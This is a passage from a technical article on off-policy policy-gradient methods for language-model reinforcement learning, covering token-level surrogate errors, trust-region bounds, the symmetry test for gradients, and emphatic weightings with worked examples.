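| $p_2$ | 0.5 | 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 | 1 | 0.6 |

A right first token has a value of 0.9 under $\pi$, because $\pi$ gets the second token right more often than $\mu$ did, but the surrogate still uses $\mu$'s value of 0.8. The second token matters only after a right first token, which happens 60% of the time under $\pi$, but the surrogate still uses $\mu$'s 50%.

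*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that only the prefix ratio is needed. The suffix ratio averages to 1 under $\mu$ given the state and the token at position $t$, so multiplying a quantity already fixed at token $t$ by this ratio adds variance without changing the average. This is correct if the quantity is the advantage under the current policy, $A^\pi(s_t,y_t)$. But trainers usually have only the rewards of finished responses sampled from $\mu$, which depend on the same later tokens as the suffix ratio. In the example, restoring only the prefix ratio gives 0.8 and 0.6, which corrects the derivative for $p_2$ but leaves the derivative for $p_1$ unchanged.

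### One hundred small changes

Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each right with probability $p$, and earns a reward of 1 only if all are right. Expected reward is $p^{100}$, and its derivative is $100p^{99}$. Let $\mu$ have $p=0.90$ and $\pi$ have $p=0.91$.

For token $t$, the surrogate multiplies the probability that $\mu$ gets every earlier token right, $0.9^{t-1}$, by the probability that it gets every later token right, $0.9^{100-t}$. The product is $0.9^{99}$ at every position, so the surrogate gradient is $100\times0.9^{99}\approx0.00295$ for any current $p$. At $p=0.91$, the true derivative is about 0.00881, which is 2.99 times as large.

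The token-level ratio is $0.91/0.90\approx1.011$ for a right token and $0.09/0.10=0.9$ for a wrong one, both well inside the common clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. But at every position the surrogate leaves out the ratios of the other 99 tokens, each about 1.011. At the first token these all belong to the suffix ratio, and at the last token they all belong to the prefix ratio. Near the middle they are split about evenly, so the prefix and suffix ratios are each about 1.7.

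Here the surrogate gradient has the right sign and only its size is wrong. A larger learning rate would fix this if every gradient were too small by the same factor, but the factor depends on length. For a 10-token version of the task, the true gradient is only 1.10 times the surrogate gradient. In a batch that mixes the short and long versions, the surrogate gives the long one too little weight. If the two versions depend on different parameters, the combined gradient therefore also points in the wrong direction.

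The factor of 3 comes from a hard task, on which $\mu$ succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. On easier tasks, the error is smaller within the same clipping range. If a response has 1,000 tokens, each right with probability 0.999, $\mu$ succeeds 37% of the time. Raising the probability to 0.9992 lowers the ratio for a wrong token to 0.8, the edge of the range. The true gradient is then 1.22 times the surrogate's.

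### When the sign is wrong

The surrogate gradient can also point in the wrong direction. Let a response have two tokens, each independently equal to 1 with probability $p$ and to 0 otherwise, and let the reward be 1 if exactly one token is 1. Expected reward is $2p(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2-4p$. The samples come from $\mu$, which has $p=0.3$.

Under $\mu$, a sequence is rewarded with probability 0.7 if it starts with a 1 and 0.3 if it starts with a 0, so a 1 in the first position raises the expected reward by 0.4. In the second position, a 1 is rewarded after a 0, which happens 70% of the time, and a 0 is rewarded after a 1, which happens 30% of the time, so a 1 again raises the expected reward by 0.4. The surrogate's slope is therefore 0.8, and it is the same for every $p$ because the surrogate always uses the frequencies under $\mu$.

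| $p$ | Expected reward | True slope | Surrogate's forecast of expected reward | Surrogate's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.8 |
| 0.36 | 0.461 | 0.56 | 0.468 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | −0.8 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

Maximising the surrogate without any limit would move the policy to $p=1$. Both tokens would then always be 1 and the policy would never earn a reward, although the surrogate estimate of its expected reward is 0.98. Omitting the prefix ratio and omitting the suffix ratio contribute equally to this failure. Including the suffix ratio changes the apparent benefit of a 1 in the first position from 0.4 to $1-2p$, and including the prefix ratio makes the same correction in the second position.

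Keeping both token-level ratios within 20% of 1 would stop the policy at $p=0.36$, where expected reward has risen. Drawing new samples at that point would give the correct slope of 0.56, and repeating the process would move the policy towards the optimum at 0.5.

With longer responses, such a limit may not prevent the reversal. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and earns a reward if exactly 32 of them are 1. Expected reward peaks at $p=0.32$, so a policy that starts at 0.30 passes the peak when the token-level ratio for a 1 reaches about 1.07. The surrogate's slope is still positive beyond that point.

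### The exact error

The size of the error has an exact formula. The true change in expected reward is the average of $R(w-1)$ under $\mu$, where $w$ is the sequence-level ratio. For two tokens, $w-1=\rho_1\rho_2-1=(\rho_1-1)\rho_2+(\rho_2-1)$. Repeating this step for a longer response gives

$$w-1=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\,\rho_{>t}.$$

If we replace every suffix ratio by 1, only $\sum_t(\rho_t-1)$ is left, and the average of $R\sum_t(\rho_t-1)$ is the surrogate $L_\mu(\pi)$. It makes no difference that the surrogate was defined with advantages, because $\rho_t-1$ averages to zero under $\mu$ at every state. Subtracting the exact expression from the surrogate gives the identity that Qi and colleagues prove:

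$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=L_\mu(\pi)-\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)(1-\rho_{>t})\Big].$$

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity and describes $\Delta$ as the error from setting the suffix correction to 1.

In the two-token example, the only rewarded response has probability 0.4 under $\mu$, and its two tokens have ratios 1.2 and 1.125, so $\Delta=0.4\times0.2\times(1-1.125)=-0.01$. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.13, and subtracting $\Delta$ gives the true gain of 0.14.

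The prefix ratio is absent from this formula only because of how we expanded the product, and the surrogate gradient omits that ratio too. Expanding the product from the other end gives $w-1=\sum_t\rho_{<t}(\rho_t-1)$, which leads to the performance difference identity and puts the whole error in the prefix ratios. Either the prefix or the suffix ratios alone can account for the full error in the surrogate's value. Accounting for the error in its gradient requires both, because the derivative at token $t$ depends on the ratios on both sides of it.

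Zheng and colleagues write each ratio as $\rho_t=1+\delta_t$ and multiply out. The sequence-level ratio is then 1, plus the sum of the $\delta_t$, plus all products of two or more of them. The surrogate drops the products, which they justify by assuming that each $\delta_t$ is small. That assumption is too weak for long responses, because $T$ tokens have $T(T-1)/2$ pairs. Roughly, the total of the deviations over the response must be small. In the 100-token example, every $\delta_t$ in a fully correct response is about 0.011. The sum of the $\delta_t$ is 1.11, the 4,950 pairs add 0.61, and larger products add another 0.30. The surrogate keeps only the 1.11, so it predicts 55% of the true gain.

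Zheng and colleagues split each token-level ratio into two factors, one for training-inference mismatch and one for staleness. Updating less aggressively reduces only the staleness. The mismatch can be large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. In *Trust Region Masking*, Li and colleagues describe how a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks a model uses, so that a token that had probability 0.9 in the generation software can have a probability of about 0.001 in training.

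### How far apart can the gradients be?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, bound the difference between the exact and token-level gradients for a single sampled response. The exact gradient multiplies the score of token $t$ by $w$ and the token-level gradient multiplies it by $\rho_t$, so the error in that coefficient is

$$w-\rho_t=\rho_t\Big(\prod_{j\ne t}\rho_j-1\Big).$$

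Let $D=\sum_t|\log\rho_t|$ be the total movement of the log-probabilities along the response. Since $|e^x-1|\le e^{|x|}-1$, the absolute value of the coefficient error is at most $e^D-1$. Adding up the tokens gives

$$\|g_{\text{exact}}-g_{\text{token}}\|\le|A|\,(e^D-1)\sum_t\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\|,$$

where $A$ is the advantage assigned to the response.

For a fully correct response in the 100-token example, $D\approx1.105$ and the bound on each coefficient error is 2.02. The actual error is 2.01. The bound is this close because all the ratios change in the same direction. When some rise and others fall, their changes partly cancel in $w$ but still add up in $D$. For example, if the log-probabilities of 1,000 tokens each move by 0.01, then $D=10$ and the bound is about 22,000. If half of those log-probabilities rise and half fall, $w$ is 1 and the actual error is only about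 0.01.

The result also concerns one response at a time, whereas training follows a gradient averaged over responses. To bound the error in this average, we need a measure of the distance between two distributions. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, or equivalently the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ and $\mu(\cdot\mid s)$ at any state.

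If the two policies generate text in parallel, with their random choices matched as closely as possible, they pick different tokens with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. The probability that their texts differ after $n$ tokens is then at most $n\varepsilon$. The distributions of states at token $t$ therefore differ by at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$ in total variation. For rewards between 0 and 1, the values $Q^\pi$ and $Q^\mu$ at token $t$ differ by at most $(T-t)\varepsilon$.

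Let $G$ be the largest value, over all states, of $\sum_a\|\nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s)\|$. In the formulas for the two gradients, the error in $Q$ contributes at most $G(T-t)\varepsilon$ at token $t$. The error in the state distribution contributes at most $G(t-1)\varepsilon$. (The total variation distance is half the summed difference, but subtracting ½ from $Q$, which changes nothing because $\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s)=0$, halves its largest absolute value.) The two contributions add up to $G(T-1)\varepsilon$ at every position, and over the whole response

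$$\|\nabla_\theta J-\nabla_\theta L_\mu\|\le G\,T(T-1)\,\varepsilon.$$

The example with the wrong sign attains this bound. It has $T=2$, $G=2$ and $\varepsilon=|p-0.3|$, so the bound is $4|p-0.3|$, which is exactly the difference between the slopes $2-4p$ and 0.8. The bound becomes uninformative for long responses. Neither gradient can be longer than $GT/2$, so they can never differ by more than $GT$, and the bound adds nothing to this limit once $(T-1)\varepsilon$ reaches 1. If one token's distribution can move by 0.01, that happens at 101 tokens.

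### Trust-region bounds

Most of the theory concerns the surrogate's value rather than its gradient. If the error $\Delta$ is certain to be smaller than the gain the surrogate predicts, the new policy must be better than $\mu$. The set of policies close enough to $\mu$ for this guarantee to hold is called a *trust region*.

The bound behind TRPO, as Qi and colleagues restate it, is

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ge L_\mu(\pi)-\frac{2\xi\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon^2,$$

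where $\xi$ is the largest absolute advantage and $\gamma<1$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The surrogate here includes the same discounting. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as an effective length, so the penalty grows with the square of the length and the square of the change per token. Language-model training normally has no discounting. With $\gamma=1$ the penalty is infinite and the bound is useless.

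Qi and colleagues derive a replacement for responses of at most $T$ tokens:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ge L_\mu(\pi)-2\xi\,T(T-1)\,\varepsilon^2,$$

where $\xi$ is now the largest absolute reward. The proof starts from the formula for $\Delta$. At any state, $|\rho_t-1|$ averages twice the total variation distance, so at most $2\varepsilon$. Likewise $|1-\rho_{>t}|$ averages twice the distance between the two policies' continuations, so at most $2(T-t)\varepsilon$. Multiplying these limits and summing over $t$ gives the penalty.

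The actual error can grow with the square of the length, as the bound allows. In the example with the wrong sign, the error is $2\varepsilon^2$, while the formula with $\xi=1$ allows $4\varepsilon^2$. Subtracting ½ from every reward leaves the error unchanged and halves $\xi$, so the bound then equals the error exactly. The example extends to any length if the reward is 1 when the number of 1s in the response is odd, and the probability of a 1 is close to zero under $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ under $\pi$. The surrogate gain is then about $T\varepsilon$. When $T\varepsilon$ is small, the true gain is lower by about $T(T-1)\varepsilon^2$, which is again what the bound allows after subtracting ½. No bound that uses only $\varepsilon$, $T$ and the range of rewards can grow more slowly with length and still hold in all cases.

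With rewards between 0 and 1, the surrogate's forecast can't exceed $T\varepsilon$. The bound can thus guarantee an improvement only if $T\varepsilon$ is larger than $2T(T-1)\varepsilon^2$, so $\varepsilon$ must be below $1/(2(T-1))$. For 4,096 tokens, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.00012 at every state.

Clipping does not enforce anything like this. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.808, which is inside the usual clipping range, yet 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens. If that could happen at every state, the penalty would exceed 1 for responses of only five tokens. Conversely, a token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far outside the range, although less than 0.01 of the probability has moved.

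Qi and colleagues offer another bound, which they describe as tighter for long responses. Its penalty is $4\xi\bar D$, where $\bar D$ is the total variation distance at each state, summed along a response and averaged over responses from $\mu$. This penalty avoids both the square of the length and the worst state. The bound limits how much worse the new policy can be, but it can never guarantee an improvement. Because the average of $|\rho_t-1|$ is twice the total variation distance, the surrogate is at most $2\xi\bar D$, which is half the penalty.

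Mao and colleagues let the limit vary with position. If the total variation distance at token $j$ never exceeds $\ell_j$, and its average at token $t$ is $u_t$, then

$$|\Delta|\le4\xi\sum_{t<T}u_t\sum_{j>t}\ell_j.$$

The bound alone doesn't establish that early tokens need stricter limits. The sum in the bound multiplies the average change at an early token by the limits at all later tokens, and Mao and colleagues conclude that early changes add more error, in proportion to the remaining length. This follows if the limits stay fixed while the averages vary. But the same sum also multiplies the limit at a late token by the averages at all earlier ones. If $u_t=\ell_t$ at every position, the sum runs over all pairs of tokens and a token's position makes no difference, just as every token in the 100-token example lacks the same 99 ratios.

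They also show that limiting the average change over every prefix to $\delta_b$ replaces one factor of $\varepsilon$ in the quadratic penalty with $\delta_b$. This can shrink the penalty considerably but leaves the factor $T(T-1)$. With the limits Mao and colleagues set for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and responses of up to 8,000 tokens, the penalty exceeds 350,000 for a reward between 0 and 1.

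### The bounds at realistic lengths

In *Trust Region Masking*, Li and colleagues seek bounds that remain useful at such lengths. They start from the performance difference identity, in which the error at token $t$ is the difference between a function's average over $\pi$'s states and its average over $\mu$'s. For rewards between 0 and 1, the function never exceeds $2\varepsilon$ in absolute value, so the error at token $t$ is at most $4\varepsilon$ times the total variation distance between the state distributions. The bounds differ in how they limit that distance.

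Adding up the changes token by token bounds the total variation distance between the two policies' state distributions at position $t$ by $(t-1)\varepsilon$, which leads to the quadratic penalty. We can cap this bound at 1, since total variation can't be larger. KL divergence gives a bound that grows only with the square root of the position. Let $\delta$ be the largest KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions at any state. KL divergences add up along a response, and Pinsker's inequality says that total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so the distance between state distributions is at most $\sqrt{(t-1)\delta/2}$. This distance is also at most $W$, the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over whole responses, because the distributions of partial responses can't differ by more than those of complete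 ones.

Li and colleagues work out two versions of an example with $T=4{,}096$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$. In one, only KL divergences are known, and Pinsker's inequality gives $\varepsilon\approx0.0071$ and $W\approx0.071$. In the other, the total variation distances are known to be smaller, with $\varepsilon=0.005$ and $W=0.05$.

| Limit on the distance between state distributions | Bound on the error | From KL alone | With known total variation |
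|---|---|---|---|
| $(t-1)\varepsilon$ | $2T(T-1)\varepsilon^2$ | 1,677 | 839 |
| $(t-1)\varepsilon$, capped at 1 | at most $4T\varepsilon$ | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| $\sqrt{(t-1)\delta/2}$ | $\tfrac83T^{3/2}\varepsilon\sqrt{\delta/2}$ | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| $W$ | $4T\varepsilon W$ | 8.2 | 4.1 |

In both versions, the bound in the last row is about 205 times smaller than the classical bound in the first. An error bound of 4.1 is still larger than any possible change in expected reward, since the reward in the example lies between 0 and 1, although Li and colleagues call the result non-vacuous. Because the whole-response distributions differ by at most 0.05, expected reward can't change by more than 0.05. The bound could therefore guarantee an improvement only if the surrogate predicted a gain above 4.1, which would overstate the true gain by more than 4.05.

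The bound in the last row grows in proportion to $T$ only if $W$ stays fixed as responses get longer, which requires the typical change per token to shrink. The example assumes a KL divergence of 0.01 for the whole response, so the average token's divergence is about 40 times smaller than the maximum. If every token had the maximum divergence, Pinsker's inequality would give $W\le\sqrt{T\delta/2}$, and the bound would again grow as $T^{3/2}$.

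For the $T^{3/2}$ bound to fall below 1 when only KL divergences are known, $\delta$ must be less than about $3\times10^{-6}$ at 4,096 tokens and about $1.3\times10^{-7}$ at 32,768. The paper's experiments include a threshold of 0.05, 500 times the value in the illustration.

Li and colleagues also derive a bound that replaces the worst-case distance at the current token with its average at that position:

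$$|\Delta|\le4\sum_t\bar D_t\,\min\!\Big(1,\ (T-t)\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{(T-t)\delta/2}\Big),$$

where $\bar D_t$ is the average total variation distance at position $t$ under $\mu$. It helps when a few positions account for most of the change, but if every position is equally bad it gives the same 35.0 and 24.7 as the bound with the square root. It also still contains $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the largest distances at any state.

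Those maxima are hard to verify because they range over every partial response that could occur, while a batch contains only a few. Averages can't replace them, as a small example by Li and colleagues shows. Suppose the policies agree everywhere except at one state, which $\mu$ reaches with probability $q$ and where their KL divergence is 1. As $q$ shrinks, the average divergence goes to zero, but the maximum stays at 1. The masking in the paper's title, which discards every sampled response that contains a token above the threshold, doesn't solve this problem. Li and colleagues state that their guarantee requires the threshold to hold at all reachable states, so it doesn't apply whenever there is a response to discard.

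They therefore add a version without that assumption. It takes the surrogate on the accepted responses and subtracts three terms: a bound $B$ on the surrogate's error there, the fraction $r$ of responses rejected, and $W$. The true change in reward on the accepted responses is at most $W$, so the surrogate there is at most $W+B$. The subtraction therefore leaves at most $-r$, which is never positive, so this version can't guarantee an improvement for any pair of policies, however short the response.

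## Is an update that ignores distribution shift the gradient of any objective?

The trust-region bounds cover one set of samples and one change of policy. A training run makes thousands of updates, and small errors in their direction could add up. If the direction at every $\theta$ is the gradient of one fixed function, small enough steps keep increasing that function, so the policy can't cycle. Older results in reinforcement learning show that an update that ignores part of the effect of $\theta$ on later states need not be the gradient of any function and can lead to a bad policy.

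### The symmetry test

Let $F(\theta)$ be the update direction, with one component for each parameter. If $F$ is the gradient of a function $H$, then the derivative of component $j$ with respect to $\theta_i$ is a second derivative of $H$. The order of differentiation makes no difference for smooth functions, so

$$\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial\theta_i}=\frac{\partial^2H}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}=\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

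The matrix of these derivatives must therefore be symmetric. If the matrix for a smooth update is not symmetric at some point, no function has that update as its gradient near that point. If the matrix is symmetric at every $\theta$, and $\theta$ can take any value, the update is the gradient of some function.

In the two-token task, expected reward is $p_1p_2$ and its gradient is $(p_2,\,p_1)$. The derivative of the first component with respect to $p_2$ and the derivative of the second with respect to $p_1$ are both 1.

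### The missing discount factor

Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, applied this test to a very common update. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps after the start by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma<1$. The gradient of the discounted return is

$$\nabla_\theta J_\gamma=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

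The discount appears both in $Q_\gamma$, where it discounts the rewards that follow step $t$, and in the outer factor $\gamma^t$, which gives less weight to later states. Most implementations keep the discount in $Q_\gamma$ and omit the outer factor. Nota and Thomas found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including TRPO and PPO, omit it, though only one of the eight original papers mentions this. A practical reason to omit the factor is that it makes late updates tiny in long tasks. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) point out in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* that simulated robots often train with $\gamma=0.99$ on tasks that last 1,000 steps, so the outer factor would multiply the last updates by about 0.00004.

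The counterexample of Nota and Thomas has the same structure as the two-token task. If the first choice happens at $t=0$ and the second at $t=1$, the discounted return is $\gamma p_1p_2$ and its gradient is $(\gamma p_2,\,\gamma p_1)$. Omitting the outer factor changes this to $(\gamma p_2,\,p_1)$. The cross-derivatives are then $\gamma$ and 1, so the update is not the gradient of any function when $\gamma<1$.

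Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the policy moves around a small square: $p_1$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, $p_2$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, then $p_1$ falls back to 0.5 and $p_2$ falls back to 0.8. The gains implied by the update along the four sides add up to $0.072+0.060-0.081-0.050=0.001$ per lap. Any function of the policy would have a net change of zero, because the policy ends where it started.

In this example the failure does no harm. Both components are positive, so both probabilities rise towards 1, which is the best policy.

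Nota and Thomas give a second example in which the same omission is disastrous. One parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing action $a_1$ over $a_2$ in every state. At the first state, $a_1$ earns 1 and $a_2$ loses 1, and both lead to the second state, where $a_1$ loses 2 but leads to a reward of 100, while $a_2$ earns 2 but leads to a loss of 100. Always choosing $a_1$ is best. Let $\gamma=0$, so that $Q_\gamma$ counts only the immediate reward. Multiplying each entry in the table by $p(1-p)$ gives a contribution to the update.

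| | First state | Second state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the undiscounted return | 2 | 196 | 198 |
| Gradient of the discounted return | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Update without the outer factor | 2 | −4 | −2 |

Following either gradient raises $p$, but the update lowers it at every value of $\theta$. The policy therefore approaches always choosing $a_2$, which has the lowest possible return under both objectives (−1 with discounting and −99 without). This happens because the update gives the second state full weight but ignores the reward of 100 that depends on the action chosen there.

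Setting $\gamma=0$ is extreme. In this task, the total for general $\gamma$ is $200\gamma-2$, so any $\gamma$ above 0.01 corrects the sign. Nota and Thomas note that longer tasks can produce the same failure with $\gamma=0.99$ or higher. In an October 2026 revision, they limit their claim to updates that use fresh samples and exact values of $Q_\gamma$. Algorithms that reuse old samples or rescale the gradient need separate analysis.

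### A biased gradient of the undiscounted return

Two later papers treat the update as an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return $J$, which is usually what people care about. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, starts from an identity that holds for every $\gamma$:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_s d_\gamma(s)\,V_\gamma(s),$$

where $V_\gamma$ is the discounted value and $d_\gamma(s)$ is the probability of starting at $s$ plus $(1-\gamma)$ times the expected number of later visits. The product rule then gives

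$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_s d_\gamma(s)\,\nabla_\theta V_\gamma(s)+\sum_s V_\gamma(s)\,\nabla_\theta d_\gamma(s).$$

The first sum is the common update. The common update omits the second sum, which comes from the effect of $\theta$ on which states occur. In the two-token task, this second sum equals $(1-\gamma)p_2$ for the first probability and zero for the second. Adding it to $(\gamma p_2,\,p_1)$ restores $(p_2,\,p_1)$.

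The starting probabilities don't depend on $\theta$, so the missing part always contains the factor $1-\gamma$. Nota uses this to prove that the gradient of $J$ goes to zero if $\gamma$ approaches 1 at least as fast as the step size shrinks. The proof assumes a bound on the score, which Nota acknowledges standard neural networks rarely satisfy. The result is also of little use to a trainer who keeps $\gamma$ fixed, because the constant multiplying $1-\gamma$ can be large. In the disastrous example at $\gamma=0$, the missing part is $200p(1-p)$ and the gradient of $J$ is $198p(1-p)$.

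Tang and colleagues derive the same split and call the common update a partial gradient of the undiscounted value. Estimating the other part would require undiscounted values, which are noisy in long tasks. In their robot-control experiments, raising PPO's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 generally made performance worse. A biased update can therefore work better in practice, even though it is not the gradient of any objective.

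### New values at old states

Discounting isn't the only way to lose the effect of $\theta$ on later states. Degris, White and Sutton's off-policy actor-critic (2012) learns a policy $\pi$ from the actions of a separate policy $\mu$, which may never change. According to Graves, Imani and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings*, its objective is the average value of $\pi$ over the states that $\mu$ visits:

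$$J_{\text{exc}}(\theta)=\sum_s d^\mu(s)\,V^\pi(s).$$

This objective asks how well $\pi$ would do if it took over from $\mu$ at a random moment. The weights $d^\mu(s)$ really are constants here. But $V^\pi(s)$ depends on $\theta$ through the choice at $s$ and also through every later choice, so its derivative has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{exc}}=\sum_s d^\mu(s)\sum_a\Big[Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s)+\pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta Q^\pi(s,a)\Big].$$

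Degris and colleagues dropped the second part because it is hard to estimate. Graves and colleagues call what remains a *semi-gradient*.

The original justification was a theorem, but an erratum by Degris and colleagues later made clear that it holds only for tabular policies, which have separate parameters for every state. With such a policy, each state contributes to different entries of the update vector, so the update is zero only if every state's contribution is zero. This is true whatever positive weights multiply the contributions, so wrong weights can slow learning but don't change where it can stop.

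This argument doesn't show that the update is a gradient. Even a tabular policy can fail the symmetry test, because $Q^\pi$ at an early state depends on the parameters of later states, but the update at those later states lacks the matching dependence on the early state's parameters, which the dropped term would have supplied. An update that fails the test doesn't necessarily reach the wrong policy.

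### When two states share parameters

When states share parameters, their contributions to the update can oppose each other, and the state weights then determine the update's direction. *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (Imani, Graves and White, 2018) demonstrates this with a three-state task. From the start state $s_0$, action $a_0$ leads to $s_1$ and action $a_1$ leads to $s_2$. The policy can't distinguish $s_1$ from $s_2$, so it must choose $a_0$ with the same probability $x$ in both, but $a_0$ is better at $s_1$ and $a_1$ is better at $s_2$.

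The policy $\mu$ chooses $a_0$ a quarter of the time, so it reaches $s_2$ three times as often as $s_1$. Suppose $a_0$ earns 2 at $s_1$, $a_1$ earns 1 at $s_2$, and all other rewards are zero. The best policy always chooses $a_0$. Let $\pi$ start close to this policy, choosing $a_0$ with probability 0.9 in every state.

| State | Weight under $\mu$ | Full weight | Effect of raising $x$ on the reward there |
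|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0.125 | 0.575 | +2 |
| $s_2$ | 0.375 | 0.425 | −1 |
| Derivative with respect to $x$ | −0.125 | +0.725 | |

The semi-gradient lowers $x$, although raising it would improve the objective. As $x$ falls, $s_1$ becomes less valuable, and once $x$ is below one third the policy also starts to favor $a_1$ at $s_0$. It ends up choosing $a_1$ everywhere, and the objective falls from about 1.08 to 0.875, while the best policy scores 1.25. The full gradient improved the same nearly optimal starting policy. Imani and colleagues ran the experiment with exact values, so estimation error in $Q^\pi$ can't explain the semi-gradient's failure.

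The semi-gradient fails the symmetry test here too. If $p$ is the probability of $a_0$ at $s_0$, the semi-gradient's components are $\tfrac12(3x-1)$ for $p$ and −0.125 for $x$. The derivative of the first with respect to $x$ is 1.5, but the derivative of the second with respect to $p$ is zero. Graves and colleagues show that, at any one policy, the semi-gradient matches the gradient of an objective with different state weights. In this example the weight of $s_1$ is initially −0.325, so the matching objective increases when the policy does worse there. These weights change as $p$ changes, so the semi-gradient is not the gradient of a single objective throughout the run.

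### Emphatic weightings

The full weights in the table are *emphatic weightings*. A state's emphatic weight $m(s)$ is its own weight in the objective plus the emphatic weights of the states that lead to it, each multiplied by the probability that $\pi$ moves from there to $s$. (With discounting, $\gamma$ multiplies the second part.) Under $\mu$, $s_1$ has weight 0.125. The start state has weight 0.5 and $\pi$ moves from it to $s_1$ with probability 0.9, which adds 0.45. With these weights, the dropped term returns:

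$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{exc}}=\sum_s m(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Imani and colleagues proved this for any smooth policy, including policies with shared parameters. The proof unrolls the value function as in the proof of the policy gradient theorem, but starts from the states that $\mu$ visits.

Expected reward for a language model counts only the value at the prompt. If we give every later state zero weight of its own, then $m(sa)=\pi(a\mid s)\,m(s)$, and $m$ is the state distribution of $\pi$. To estimate emphatic weights from samples, the algorithm keeps a running number and multiplies it by the importance ratio of each action. If this number starts at 1 on the prompt, it equals the prefix ratio.

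It therefore has the prefix ratio's variance. On an 11-state version of the task with longer episodes, Graves and colleagues found that estimated weights did clearly worse than exact ones. A partial correction can still help. In the three-state task, weights halfway between those under $\mu$ and the full weights were enough to reach the best policy.

### What carries over to language models

RLHF implementations normally don't discount rewards, and with $\gamma=1$ the update that Nota and Thomas criticise is the true gradient. The discounting error would arise if a trainer discounted later rewards.

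A language model computes every token's probability from the same parameters, so its states always share them. It sees the whole prefix, so it doesn't confuse two states in the strict sense of the three-state task. If it could learn the best choice at every state, the state weights would again eventually stop mattering. Graves and colleagues suggest this as one reason semi-gradients work well with large neural networks. But a model in the middle of training is far from that point, so the state weights still matter.

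The token-level surrogate differs from the semi-gradient only in that it holds the values fixed as well as the states. In the two-token task, with samples from $\mu=(0.5,\,0.8)$, we can restore the missing prefix and suffix ratios separately and apply the symmetry test to each result.

| Ratios restored | Component for $p_1$ | Component for $p_2$ | Cross-derivatives | Gradient of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
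| Neither | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | the surrogate $L_\mu$ |
| Suffix only | $p_2$ | 0.5 | 1 and 0 | no function |
| Prefix only | 0.8 | $p_1$ | 0 and 1 | no function |
| Both | $p_2$ | $p_1$ | 1 and 1 | expected reward $J$ |

The semi-gradient corresponds to the second row, since it uses the values of $\pi$ at the states of $\mu$. Restoring one ratio brings the update closer to the total derivative in this task, but the update is then no longer a gradient.

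With $\mu$ fixed, the unclipped surrogate has a true gradient, and Nota and Thomas make the same point about the fixed-batch objectives of PPO and TRPO. But in the earlier task that rewards exactly one 1, the policy that maximizes the surrogate never earns a reward. Drawing new samples avoids this problem but changes the surrogate, so a whole run climbs a series of different surrogates, and progress on one may not be progress on the next.

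Smaller steps don't remove the errors in either counterexample. Nota and Thomas's update is wrong even with fresh samples, and in the three-state task $\mu$ stays fixed however far $\pi$ moves. But language-model trainers replace $\mu$ every few steps, so smaller steps, or fewer per batch, bring the run closer to ordinary gradient ascent on expected reward, apart from any training-inference mismatch.

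## What do training methods do about the missing factors, and does it work?

Frequent sampling keeps $\pi$ close to $\mu$, but language-model trainers rarely make the two equal. Generation is the bottleneck, since a response's tokens are produced one at a time and extra processors don't make a long response finish sooner. As Zheng and colleagues explain, trainers therefore generate a large batch of responses at once, split it into mini-batches and update the policy on each in turn. By the last mini-batch, the policy is several updates away from $\mu$. Asynchronous systems keep generating while training continues, so a single response may contain tokens from several versions of the model.

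Training-inference mismatch, the numerical part of the gap, arises because the generation and training programs add the same numbers in different orders or store them at different precisions, which changes the rounding errors. Generation software can also produce different numerical results for the same input, because operators often switch off the slower routines that would prevent this.

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that the training software computes from the parameters that generated the batch. The earlier split of the token-level ratio into mismatch and staleness is then

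$$\rho_t=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}}_{\text{mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

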